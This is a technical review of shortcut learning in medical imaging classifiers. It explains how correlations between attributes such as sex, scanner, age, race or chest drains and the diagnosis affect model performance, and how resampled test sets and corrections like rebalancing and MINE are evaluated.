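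Networks trained at a phi of 1 lost 0.21 in AUROC on a balanced test set. In the scanner experiment, the corresponding losses were 0.39 and 0.50. Networks trained on balanced data performed about equally well on all four test mixtures. As the training ratio grew, the networks missed the disease more often in women, relative to their false alarms, than in men. However, the mean difference was slightly smaller at the extreme setting than at a ratio of 5, which Knopp and colleagues attribute to a test pool of only 40 people.

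The study also gives an example of a network that encodes an attribute but makes little use of it. The researchers froze all but the final layer of the disease network trained on balanced data and retrained that layer to recognise sex. The retrained network performed well above chance, although the original disease network had shown no clear dependence on the mix of sexes.

Knopp and colleagues accept that sex can legitimately inform the diagnosis, since arterial disease affects men and women differently. They worry about training data in which the link between sex and disease is stronger than in the population, because a network may then rely on sex instead of signs of poor blood flow. They did not control for age or other illnesses.

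### Perfectly skewed chest X-rays

Jabbour and colleagues ran a simpler version in 2020, with two levels of correlation instead of nine. Their own data came from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a hospital in Michigan, and they trained networks to diagnose heart failure. One network's training set had an attribute that matched the diagnosis perfectly, while the other's was of similar size but had no correlation between the two. They tested both networks on the same 111 patients, among whom heart failure was unrelated to any of the attributes. For two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, they used pneumonia as the diagnosis and 1,000 test patients.

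When sex was the skewed attribute, AUROC was 0.66 instead of 0.81 for the Michigan patients, 0.53 instead of 0.78 for MIMIC-CXR and 0.63 instead of 0.82 for CheXpert. In networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, the heart failure score identified sex with an AUROC of 0.92 and heart failure with an AUROC of only 0.59.

Other attributes gave less clear results. Skewing by age lowered performance in the two public collections, but in the Michigan patients the loss could be chance (p = 0.20). The study detected no effect from skewing by pacemaker, although networks can easily identify a pacemaker. Few patients had one, so the skewed training set contained few cases to learn the shortcut from. The result for race was statistically significant, but only about 1 to 2% of the patients in those training sets, roughly 7 to 13 people, had heart failure.

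Jabbour and colleagues point out that changing the correlation by subsampling also changes which patients enter the training set, so a difference between two networks may come from the patients rather than the correlation. Bender and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the number of people fixed and averaging over five draws, but they could not eliminate it.

A synthetic attribute avoids the problem. Jabbour and colleagues blurred every X-ray slightly, using one of two strengths depending on the diagnosis, so the patients stayed the same and only the blur changed. They also varied how easily a network could tell the two strengths apart, choosing pairs that gave an AUROC of 0.73, 0.85 or 0.98. For every pair, blur strength matched heart failure perfectly in training and was unrelated to it in the test set.

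The results depended on the networks' starting weights. Networks that started with weights learned from photographs did badly at all three levels of blur, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.51 and 0.53, compared with 0.82 for training without the artificial link. Those first trained on the two public X-ray collections scored 0.83, 0.64 and 0.59. For these networks, the hardest blur to detect did no harm, even though it predicted the diagnosis perfectly. A network that already has useful features for chest disease is apparently less likely to learn a faint shortcut.

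### Varying the correlation and the encoding together

In a fourth design, experimenters vary both the correlation in the training data and the amount of information about the attribute in the network's embeddings. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) describe this method, which they call ShorT, in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They used age as the attribute because it is a real risk factor for many diseases, which makes a harmful shortcut hard to distinguish from sound reasoning.

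The main task was to find fluid around the lungs on public chest X-rays. Patients with fluid were on average 51.3 years old, and those without it 48.2. The researchers widened this gap to 11.2 years by dropping some older patients without fluid and some younger patients with it. They also made a balanced version in which the two age distributions roughly matched. For each version, they trained 125 networks to predict the diagnosis, with a second output for age. By strengthening or reversing the training signal from the age output, they made some networks encode age precisely and others hardly at all.

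They then measured how each network's errors changed with age, using the average effect of one year of age on the log-odds of a positive diagnosis, calculated separately for patients with and without the disease. This measure is zero under separation. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the measure averaged 0.0384 after training on the widened gap and 0.0016 after balanced training. These values correspond to changes of about 47% and 1.6% in the odds of a positive diagnosis per decade of age.

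These results distinguish encoding information from using it more directly than the retraining experiment by Knopp and colleagues. The networks held the same amount of information about age, but only those trained on correlated data used it to any great extent. In those networks, the more age information the embeddings contained, the more the errors depended on age (rank correlation of magnitude 0.67). On the original data the relationship was weak (0.22) but statistically significant, and on the balanced data there was none.

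Brown and colleagues did not plot performance against test phi, so the effect of resampling the test set has to be estimated. If a network had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.85 among younger patients, and its odds of predicting disease rose by 47% per decade of age in patients with and without the disease, its sensitivity would be about 0.88 and its specificity about 0.64 among patients 30 years older. With these two age groups as "A" and "B", the slope of balanced accuracy against test phi would be about 0.10.

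The ordinary test did not reveal a problem. The average AUROC was 0.901 for the widened gap, 0.882 for the original data and 0.883 for the balanced data. The number of test images differs between the three versions, so the researchers appear to have resampled the test images along with the training images. If so, the 0.901 comes from an aligned test set and is inflated in the same way as the aligned column in the photoacoustic table.

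The method can also give evidence against a shortcut. Brown and colleagues tested a skin disease model whose errors depended strongly on age. The network encoded age well, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. Changing how much age information the network encoded made no consistent difference to its errors, so they conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. They suggest other causes, such as a condition that looks different in older patients or less reliable labels. A resampled test by age would probably have shown a slope for this model. ShorT indicates only whether a shortcut is present, not how large it is, and it requires training more than a hundred networks.

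### What decides the size of the slope

None of these experiments found a threshold below which a correlation is harmless. In the photoacoustic study, the slope grew steadily with training phi, and whether a slope of 0.06 or 0.16 counts as visible depends on the number of test patients. The age study found a shortcut at a lower correlation. Always guessing the average age there gives an average error of 13.6 years, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 years if ages follow a bell-shaped distribution. The gap of 11.2 years between ill and healthy patients, which produced a strong shortcut, then corresponds to a correlation of at most 0.33. The original gap of 3.1 years corresponds to at most 0.09 and produced a weak shortcut that 125 networks were enough to detect.

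The studies do differ in how easily a network can detect the attribute. The next table compares networks trained at a phi of 0 with those trained at a phi of 1 or -1. All the diagnostic results come from test sets in which attribute and diagnosis were uncorrelated.

| Attribute and study | AUROC for detecting the attribute | Diagnosis, balanced training | Diagnosis, fully correlated training |
|---|---|---|---|
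| Scanner, Bender and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.50 and 0.61 |
| Sex, Michigan, Jabbour and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Sex, MIMIC-CXR, Jabbour and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Sex, CheXpert, Jabbour and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Blur, easy to detect, Jabbour and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Blur, moderate, Jabbour and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Blur, hard to detect, Jabbour and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

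The blur rows are for networks pretrained on chest X-rays. Attributes that a network can detect almost perfectly lowered AUROC by 0.15 to 0.27 across two kinds of imaging and three diagnoses. The faintest blur did not lower it. The comparison is rough because the studies used different networks and amounts of data.

Bender and colleagues argue that their networks took the shortcut at a low training phi because the scanner was trivial to recognise and the disease was hard to recognise (AUROC about 0.77). They expect the same correlation to cause less trouble when the disease is easier to see.

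The best possible classifier, described earlier, relies more on the site when the image is less informative. The next table gives its slope for diseases at three levels of difficulty, assuming that scores follow two bell curves of equal width and that the classifier always recognises the site. The last column averages the slopes measured in the photoacoustic study for the two directions of correlation.

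| Strength of training phi | Best classifier, disease AUROC 0.77 | Best classifier, disease AUROC 0.90 | Best classifier, disease AUROC 0.97 | Measured, photoacoustic study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a training phi of 0.5, raising the disease AUROC from 0.77 to 0.97 lowers the best classifier's slope from 0.32 to 0.07. A test with 64 people would usually detect a slope of 0.32 but miss one of 0.07. The difficulty of detecting the disease stops mattering only at a phi of 1, because the site alone then determines the diagnosis.

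The measured slopes are smaller than the best classifier's slopes for a disease of the same difficulty. Bender and colleagues describe "overreliance on device fingerprints", but by this standard their networks used the scanner somewhat less than the training data justified. The gap at a phi of 0.25 could be chance, and networks trained on 96 people may not have learned to weigh the two kinds of evidence accurately. Still, the slopes are about what one should expect from ordinary training on correlated data, even if the networks had no special weakness. A steep slope results as much from the data as from the network, and a better network trained on the same 96 people might have had a steeper one.

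## Resampled tests of models trained on data as collected

Researchers who set a correlation by hand often make it much stronger than it is in hospital data. Müller and Berens, for example, drew 95% of their training images from the two groups that fit the correlation, which gives a training phi of 0.9. The scan counts in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) imply that the phi between being Black and having fluid around the lungs is only about -0.04 in CheXpert and -0.10 in MIMIC-CXR. To learn how much a model relies on an attribute after ordinary training, a researcher has to leave the training data as collected and resample only the test data.

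### Why cross-validation can't serve as the test

Brain-imaging researchers call an unwanted attribute a confound. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, define it as a variable that affects the images and whose link with the target differs between the sample and the population where doctors will use the model. The same variable can be a confound in one study and not in another. For example, a drug that changes the brain is not a confound in a study of depression if it treats depression, because its link with severity will also exist in the clinic. If the drug has nothing to do with depression, the link is an accident of recruitment, so the drug is a confound.

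Because every fold in cross-validation shares the accidental link, Rao and colleagues conclude that the test set must represent the population of interest even when the training set does not.

Their own experiments used training sets the researchers selected themselves, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size in real data. In one, a model predicted age from the brain scans of healthy people at two London hospitals with different scanners, without being told which hospital each scan came from. Age and hospital were unrelated across the full set of 272 people. The researchers drew training samples of 80 people in which those from Guy's Hospital tended to be older than those from Hammersmith, and tested the model on 136 people with no such link. The typical error was about 5.5 years, larger than after training on samples without the link. Relative accuracy also shifted in favour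 of Hammersmith for younger people and Guy's for older people.

To check whether a model had learned anything besides the hospital, the researchers also shuffled the ages among people from the same hospital and retrained the model, for a total of 500 trainings including the original. Shuffling within a hospital keeps the link between age and hospital but breaks the link between age and anatomy. A model that had learned only the hospital would do equally well when trained on shuffled ages, but the models trained on the real ages did better.

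### Confound-isolating cross-validation

Chyzhyk and colleagues based a procedure on the objection to cross-validation. They accept that the model may be confounded and test it on people among whom the target and the attribute are unrelated. The procedure suits continuous attributes such as age, which do not form the four groups that a binary attribute and a binary label would.

1. Start with everyone in the collection and estimate how common each combination of target and attribute is. The researchers place a small bell curve on each person's values and add the curves up, which gives a smooth estimate of the joint density.
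2. Estimate how common each combination would be if the two were unrelated, by multiplying the separate density of the target by that of the attribute.
3. Divide the first estimate by the second for each person. A high ratio marks a combination that the correlation has made too common, such as a young person with a high score on a test that older people find harder.
4. Discard four people at random, with higher chances for those with higher ratios.
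5. Repeat the estimates and the discarding until a fifth of the collection remains. These people form the test set.
6. Train the model on everybody else and measure its error on the test set.
7. Start again with different random numbers to get further test sets, and check how many people any two of them share.

The researchers applied this to CamCan, a British study of adults aged 18 to 88, with age as the attribute and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) as the target. The correlation between the two was -0.67 among all 608 participants and -0.17 after the algorithm discarded half of them. In the final test set it was close to zero, reported as -0.07 in the text and -0.007 in a figure caption.

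Step 7 guards against repeated test sets, which a strong correlation can cause. Two random fifths of a collection share 20% of their members on average. In Chyzhyk and colleagues' three brain-imaging problems, the test sets shared 27%, 30% and 36%, only a little more than random draws would.

Step 6 has a side effect that the paper does not discuss. The people the algorithm discards tend to fit the correlation, and they become the training set, so the correlation is stronger there than in the original collection. The same happens with two sites. If a tester takes a balanced test set of 400 images, 100 from each group, from the invented collection of 2,000, the training set has groups of 700, 100, 100 and 700. Its phi is 0.75 instead of 0.6, and a model trained on it would probably rely on the site more than a model trained on the whole collection. Splitting at random first and then resampling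 the test part avoids this, but a random fifth has only 40 images in each rare group, so the balanced test set would have 160 images instead of 400.

For a categorical attribute such as site, Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend splitting the data by site, as Howard and colleagues did, and resampling if site and target are still linked. This measures performance at an unfamiliar site, whereas a curve over test phi measures reliance on familiar sites.

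### Simulations with a known answer

Chyzhyk and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data, where they knew whether the features contained real information about the target. They compared it with deconfounding, the method Snoek and colleagues preferred, which subtracts the confound's effect. They estimated that effect from either all the data or the training data only.

In one simulation, the 100 features were related to the target only through the confound, whose correlation with the target was 0.71. The new procedure correctly found no prediction beyond chance. Deconfounding on all the data did the same, while deconfounding on the training data left a weak, non-significant result. In another simulation, the features also carried direct information about the target. The new procedure and training-only deconfounding both detected this, but deconfounding on all the data removed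 the real signal along with the confound. The pattern was similar with a weaker confound. All the relationships in these simulations were linear, which should favour deconfounding with a linear model.

### Brain scans and incomes

Results on the real data were more varied. The researchers used brain scans from CamCan and the much larger UK Biobank (9,302 participants aged 40 to 70) to calculate how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, and predicted age or fluid intelligence from this. Head motion was the confound for age. They also predicted the incomes of 8,556 UK Biobank participants from social characteristics and mental health, with educational qualifications as the confound.

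The table gives the average error on the ordinary test and on the test set without the correlation. "Chance" is the error after the researchers shuffled the targets, and the gain is the fraction by which the real model's error is below chance.

| Target and confound | Ordinary error | Chance | Gain | Error without the correlation | Chance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, head motion (CamCan) | 6.17 | 16.00 | 61% | 6.49 | 15.21 | 57% |
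| Age, head motion (UK Biobank) | 4.82 | 6.95 | 31% | 5.08 | 7.26 | 30% |
| Fluid intelligence, age (CamCan) | 4.10 | 6.05 | 32% | 4.31 | 4.60 | 6% |
| Income, qualifications (UK Biobank) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.94 | 10% |

Head motion explained little of the age predictions. For fluid intelligence, the model lost most of its advantage over chance. Its error hardly changed, but the chance error fell from 6.05 to 4.60, so the model's error alone does not show the loss. The chance error presumably fell because the algorithm had discarded many young people with high scores and old people with low ones, leaving more scores near the middle, which are easier to guess.

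Chyzhyk and colleagues conclude that age accounts for all of the fluid intelligence prediction. The evidence is a little weaker than that, because a p-value of 0.06 with about 120 people in each test set is compatible with either no information beyond age or a small amount.

The income result is harder to interpret. The spread of errors across test sets was 0.13, about nine times as large as in the ordinary test, so the p-value above 0.99 may reflect unstable test sets as much as a useless model. Training-only deconfounding suggested that the model was not useless, since its error of 0.77 was lower than the ordinary 0.79. The researchers think that qualifications, mental health and social characteristics probably all contribute and are difficult to separate.

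Deconfounding also failed in UK Biobank, where subtracting head motion from the scans gave an age-prediction error of 8.23, worse than the chance level of 7.12. Head motion is correlated with age, so the subtraction also removed information about age. Testing on resampled data avoids this problem because it does not alter the scans.

### Chest drains in training data nobody adjusted

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to chest drains. The researchers trained networks to detect pneumothorax on CheXpert images. They fixed the share of images showing the condition at half but did not control which images showed drains, so the link between drain and diagnosis reflected the hospital's practice. They drew three training sets at each of four sizes, from 4,000 to 24,000 images.

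CheXpert has no drain labels, so two data science students learned to recognise drains and labelled images until they had 300 cases of pneumothorax with a drain. The networks were also tested on images from another collection, NIH-CXR14, for which the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner supplied drain labels. Each of the three test sets had 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, and the sets differed only in how many of the pneumothorax cases had drains. The table gives the AUROC for the smallest and largest training sets.

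| Pneumothorax cases in the test set | CheXpert, 4,000 | CheXpert, 24,000 | NIH, 4,000 | NIH, 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.743 | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.698 | 0.767 | 0.582 | 0.655 |

The networks did better on patients who had already received treatment. Training on six times as many images reduced the difference only from 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert and from 0.17 to 0.16 on the NIH images. An AUROC of 0.655 for untreated patients at an outside hospital is poor, and an alert would be most useful for untreated patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had earlier found a similar difference on NIH images, with an AUROC of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without.

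None of the three test sets includes patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, so the researchers could not build a balanced or inverted set. The two AUROCs still set a rough lower limit on the slope. With "A" as the patients who have a drain, the average slope is half the difference between AUROC(A,B), which is 0.847 for the largest training set, and AUROC(B,A), which is unknown. If drains do not lower the scores of healthy patients, AUROC(B,A) is at most 0.767, and the slope is at least 0.04 on CheXpert and 0.08 on the NIH images. If a drain raises the scores of healthy patients as much as those of ill ones, and scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the slopes are about 0.09 and 0.17. Part of the difference may come from the patients, since doctors may put drains into larger and more visible collapses.

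A later experiment included the missing group but did not train on data as collected. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the test set has 25 patients for each combination of drain and pneumothorax. The training set contains only patients who have both or neither, so its phi is 1. The results therefore can't show how much a network relies on drains after training on a hospital's ordinary images.

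### Race in chest X-ray models

Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray networks make different errors for patients of different races. Glocker and colleagues asked how much of this difference came from the make-up of the test data. They trained one network on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR, using the data as collected. About 77% of the scans came from White patients, and the Black patients were on average several years younger than the White ones. Every group had enough patients for them to compare an ordinary test with a resampled one.

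The researchers examined two labels, "no finding" and fluid around the lungs. "No finding" means that the X-ray shows no disease, so a false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the network clears. For each network, the researchers chose a single decision threshold for all patients. They then resampled the test set, with replacement, so that White, Asian and Black patients were equally common and had similar ages and the same prevalence of disease.

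| Measure | Collection | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease whom the network cleared | CheXpert | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | MIMIC-CXR | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Sensitivity for fluid | CheXpert | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| | MIMIC-CXR | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Specificity for fluid | CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
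| | MIMIC-CXR | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The difference between Black and White patients in the rate of wrongly cleared patients disappeared in CheXpert and fell from 0.06 to 0.01 in MIMIC-CXR. These error rates do not depend on prevalence, so matching by age probably explains most of the change. Consistent with this, the study also found that the network's scores and embeddings placed younger patients closer to "no finding". Black patients in these hospitals are younger, so the network clears them more readily. Matching by age explains the difference, but in MIMIC-CXR's real mix of patients, the network still clears 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White ones.

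For fluid around the lungs, resampling changed little. Fluid is more common among the White patients in both collections, so "A" stands for White here. With the resampled figures, the slope of balanced accuracy is (0.06 + 0.03)/4, or about 0.02, for CheXpert and (0.05 + 0.06)/4, or about 0.03, for MIMIC-CXR. Balanced accuracy would fall by roughly 0.03 as phi goes from 0.6 to -0.6. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the best possible classifier would have slopes of about 0.03 and 0.05 if it always recognised a patient's race and used the different rates of fluid. Experiments with a hand-set training phi can't supply such an estimate, because their slopes depend on the phi the researchers chose.

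The intervals around the resampled figures are too narrow. For Black patients in CheXpert, the 95% interval for sensitivity to fluid was 0.68 to 0.74 in the original test set and 0.71 to 0.73 after resampling, although the resampled set contains no new patients. The calculation appears to have counted copied scans as separate cases. Setting aside a balanced test set before training can avoid the need for copies. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a study of pneumonia, reserved 1,000 of 26,684 X-rays, 250 for each combination of sex and diagnosis. Removing 4% of a collection also changes the training correlation very little.

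### Looking for the cause of a difference

A resampled test of models trained on data as collected can show that a difference between patients remains, but not whether the correlation in the training data caused it. Glocker and colleagues tried several ways to find out.

The researchers first tested each network on the other collection. The differences were nearly the same with either network. Black patients had a false positive rate for "no finding" of 0.23 in CheXpert and 0.25 in MIMIC-CXR, whichever network was used. The researchers take this as a sign that the differences come from the make-up of the test sets and not from a bias in the networks. But in both collections Black patients are younger and have less fluid around the lungs, so both networks could have learned the same shortcut.

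They also examined whether the networks encode race. Retraining only the last layer of the CheXpert disease network to recognise race gave AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80. The same retraining gave 0.77 to 0.79 for a network that had learned only from ordinary photographs, and so could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* used the same kind of retraining on chest X-rays, eye images and skin images, and found that disease networks encode age, race and sex in all three. The paper links this encoding to unequal performance, but the retraining alone cannot establish that link.

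Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their networks use race, though they warn that their plots could miss weak relationships. Statistical tests did show that fluid scores were distributed differently in Black patients. Another possible cause is that doctors systematically miss a disease in some patients. Resampling can't correct this because the test labels contain the same errors.

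In a second experiment by Rao and colleagues, a model predicted scores on a dementia test, and resampling by sex again changed the link between age and the target. Age was significantly correlated with the scores in five of the eight training samples where sex was not linked to the scores, but in none of the eight where it was. A difference between the two kinds of training could therefore come partly from age. For a model trained on data as collected, the most direct check on the training correlation is to train a second network on a balanced version of the same collection, as described earlier. Glocker and colleagues did not do this.

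## Using the curve to check whether a correction worked

A developer who finds a slope can try to remove it, for instance by retraining on balanced data or by penalising the network for using the attribute. The developer can then redraw the curve to compare the model before and after the correction. For a fair comparison, the developer tests both models on the same patients, whose data was not used to train or tune either model, and chooses both decision thresholds the same way.

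Testing both models on the same patients also gives a more precise estimate of the change in slope, because the models tend to fail on the same people. Suppose each of the four groups has 100 patients, the old model is right for 75% of every group and the new one for 80%, and the two disagree on 15%. The standard error of the change in slope is then 0.019, compared with 0.029 if each model had its own test patients. In a bootstrap, the tester draws the patients once per round and calculates both curves from that draw.

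### Slope and level

The line of balanced accuracy has a slope and a level, which is its height at a phi of 0. The table shows the mixed classifier from the invented case and three models that a correction might produce.

| Model | Correct at A (diseased, healthy) | Correct at B (diseased, healthy) | Level | Slope | At phi 0.6 | At phi -0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
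| Successful correction | 0.80, 0.76 | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Half of the diagnoses replaced by coin tosses | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.075 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| All diagnoses replaced by coin tosses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last model has a perfectly flat curve and no diagnostic value. The third is easier to mistake for a success. Its slope halved, but its ability to detect the disease fell in the same proportion as its reliance on the site. A tester can detect this by dividing the slope by how far the level is above 0.50. This ratio is 0.6 both before the correction and after half of the diagnoses were replaced with random guesses, and 0.07 after the successful correction.

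Even the successful correction lowers the score on the aligned set, from 0.84 to 0.79. The old and new lines cross at a phi of about 0.23, so the old model still scores higher wherever phi is above that. A correction that flattened the line at 0.70 would help only if phi fell below -0.33.

### Reversing the link between hospital and pneumonia

Published results can often be read the same way. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, mixed two public chest X-ray collections. In their 12,446 training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy cases from CheXpert, a phi of 0.8. Their 400 test images had the opposite mix, a phi of -0.8. Half the images in each set showed pneumonia, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

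The NuRD method first breaks the link between the diagnosis and a nuisance, in this case the border of the image, which shows no lung but carries traces of the hospital. One version reweights the training images, using a separate network that estimates the diagnosis from the border alone, so that images whose diagnosis the border predicts well count for less. The other version trains a generative model to produce new images in which border and diagnosis are unrelated. In both versions, the diagnostic network then trains on the unlinked data, with a penalty if its features and the diagnosis, taken together, still depend on the border.

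The penalty is included because balanced training data alone may not flatten the curve. Suppose a scanner strengthens a sharp sign of the disease and weakens a blurred one by the same amount. Adding the two signs in equal parts would cancel the scanner's effect, but a network trained on balanced data predicts best by giving the sharp sign more weight, so part of the effect stays in its score. This leftover effect only adds noise while site and diagnosis are unrelated, but it produces a slope in the curve once they are correlated.

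Puli and colleagues report accuracy at the two ends of the line. The level and slope in the table follow from those figures.

| Training method | Accuracy at phi 0.8 | Accuracy at phi -0.8 | Level | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| NuRD, reweighted images | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| NuRD, generated images | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

The reweighted version improved both numbers. Its calculated level of 0.68 matches the 68% that Puli and colleagues measured on held-out images after reweighting them to remove the link between site and disease label. The reweighted version outperforms ordinary training when phi is below about 0.2.

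The version with generated images has a lower slope than ordinary training, mostly because it is a weaker classifier. Its slope divided by its height above chance is higher, at about 3.3 against 2.5, and it performs better only below a phi of about -0.5. It was right on 90% of held-out generated images, so a developer who tested it only on synthetic images would have been badly misled. Nobody knows how much better a model that used no shortcuts could do on these data, because scanners also differ between departments of the same hospital and neither collection records them.

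### Three test sets instead of a curve

Most later studies of corrections use an aligned, a balanced and an inverted test set. For a single two-valued attribute, this loses little in principle, because two points determine the balanced accuracy line and three determine the AUROC curve, provided the sets have the same margins and draw on the same images. In practice, the aligned set is usually a held-out part of the training data while the other two come from a separate test collection, so the patients change along with phi. Reporting only three averages also leaves out the results for each of the four groups. The comparison tends to centre on the inverted set, where phi is often -0.9, a value few hospitals will ever have.

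In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) used this design to compare four corrections. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, with the patient's sex as the attribute correlated with the label. The training data held 10,400 images in each common group (healthy women, and men with fluid) and 546 in each rare one, giving a phi of 0.9.

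- Rebalancing copies images from the rare groups until all four groups are equally large.
- MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, splits the network's embedding into one part for the diagnosis and one for sex. An extra network estimates how much each part reveals about the other, and training pushes that amount down.
- Distance correlation uses the same split but needs no extra network. A formula checks whether images that are far apart in one part are also far apart in the other.
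- An adversarial classifier tries to recognise sex from a single shared embedding, while the main network learns to make this harder.

The table gives the AUROC for fluid. The average slope is the difference between the aligned and inverted results divided by 1.8, the distance between them in phi. The last column gives a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting sex from the features meant for the diagnosis, where 0.50 is chance.

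| Training method | Aligned | Balanced | Inverted | Average slope | Sex readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.458 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Rebalancing | not reported | 0.900 | 0.798 | | 0.64 |
| MINE | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.877 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Distance correlation | 0.983 | 0.830 | 0.534 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial classifier | 0.955 | 0.849 | 0.674 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

MINE passes both checks, with the smallest slope and the highest level. Distance correlation had almost no effect on the shortcut. Ranking by the aligned column would have put distance correlation above MINE.

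Three points are enough to recover the whole AUROC curve, if one ignores the change of patients:

ordinary training: AUROC = 0.805 + 0.293 × phi − 0.103 × phi²

MINE: AUROC = 0.924 + 0.034 × phi − 0.020 × phi²

The curves cross at a phi of about 0.56, and below that the corrected network is better. In this formula, the constant minus the coefficient of phi² equals the average AUROC within one sex, which is 0.91 for ordinary training and 0.94 for MINE. The uncorrected network could therefore rank people of the same sex nearly as well as the corrected one. Its collapse on the inverted set came mostly from giving men higher scores than women, the same pattern as in the photoacoustic networks.

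### Do elaborate corrections beat rebalancing?

Rebalancing needs no new mathematics, so it is the natural baseline for the other methods. In the 2024 study, MINE beat it by 0.08 in AUROC on the inverted set. Müller and Berens repeated the comparison in 2026 on the same chest X-ray task with a smaller network, and the advantage shrank to 0.01. They also tested handwritten digits, with thin or thick strokes as the attribute, and eye scans. In the eye scans, the network had to find drusen (deposits under the retina), and the attribute was an artificial filter pattern. The training phi was again 0.9. They added a fifth correction, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the distributions of the two parts of the embedding, and combined each method with rebalancing.

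| Training method | Fluid, balanced | Fluid, inverted | Drusen, balanced | Drusen, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial classifier | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
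| MMD and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with a method that separates the features, but the evidence for this is uneven. On the chest X-rays, no method beat plain rebalancing by more than 0.01, while results varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between the five training folds. On the eye scans, the combination with distance correlation reached 0.98, against 0.90 for rebalancing alone, but the result for rebalancing varied by 0.09 between folds, and the researchers had added the attribute themselves. Separation clearly helped against that artefact, but for a natural attribute, nearly all of the improvement came from rebalancing.

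The MMD results also show why the curve's level matters. MMD scored 0.74 on the balanced X-ray set, compared with 0.79 for ordinary training, and did hardly better than ordinary training on the inverted set. The correction removed some of the disease signal and kept the shortcut.

How much a correction helped depended on the training correlation. Corrections gained little on the inverted set until phi reached about 0.7 for digits and about 0.8 for eye scans. For sex in chest X-rays, several methods already helped at phi between 0.4 and 0.7. On the X-rays, training converged in 2 minutes with rebalancing, 3 minutes with rebalancing combined with distance correlation, and 52 minutes with MINE.

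On the original X-ray test set, each method had the same AUROC as on the balanced set, so sex and fluid seem to be almost unrelated there. On the original eye scans, which lack the artefact, every method scored 0.98 or 0.99. Neither original set can serve as an aligned test set, so the slope between phi 0.9 and -0.9 can't be calculated for this benchmark.

### A flat curve with a readable site

A correction can flatten the curve and still leave the attribute in the network's features. For the digits, combining MMD with rebalancing gave AUROCs of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97 on the original, balanced and inverted sets. But a simple classifier could identify the stroke thickness from the features meant for the digit in 98% of cases, compared with 80% after ordinary training. For the eye scans, a simple classifier could identify the artefact in 80% of cases after rebalancing alone, compared with 84%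 after ordinary training.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the network is used. A hospital that uses the model unchanged is affected only by the slope. But if a developer later retrains the last layer on new data in which site and diagnosis are correlated, the new layer can use the site information. Müller and Berens therefore report readability as well as AUROC, which is reasonable as long as readers don't confuse the two.

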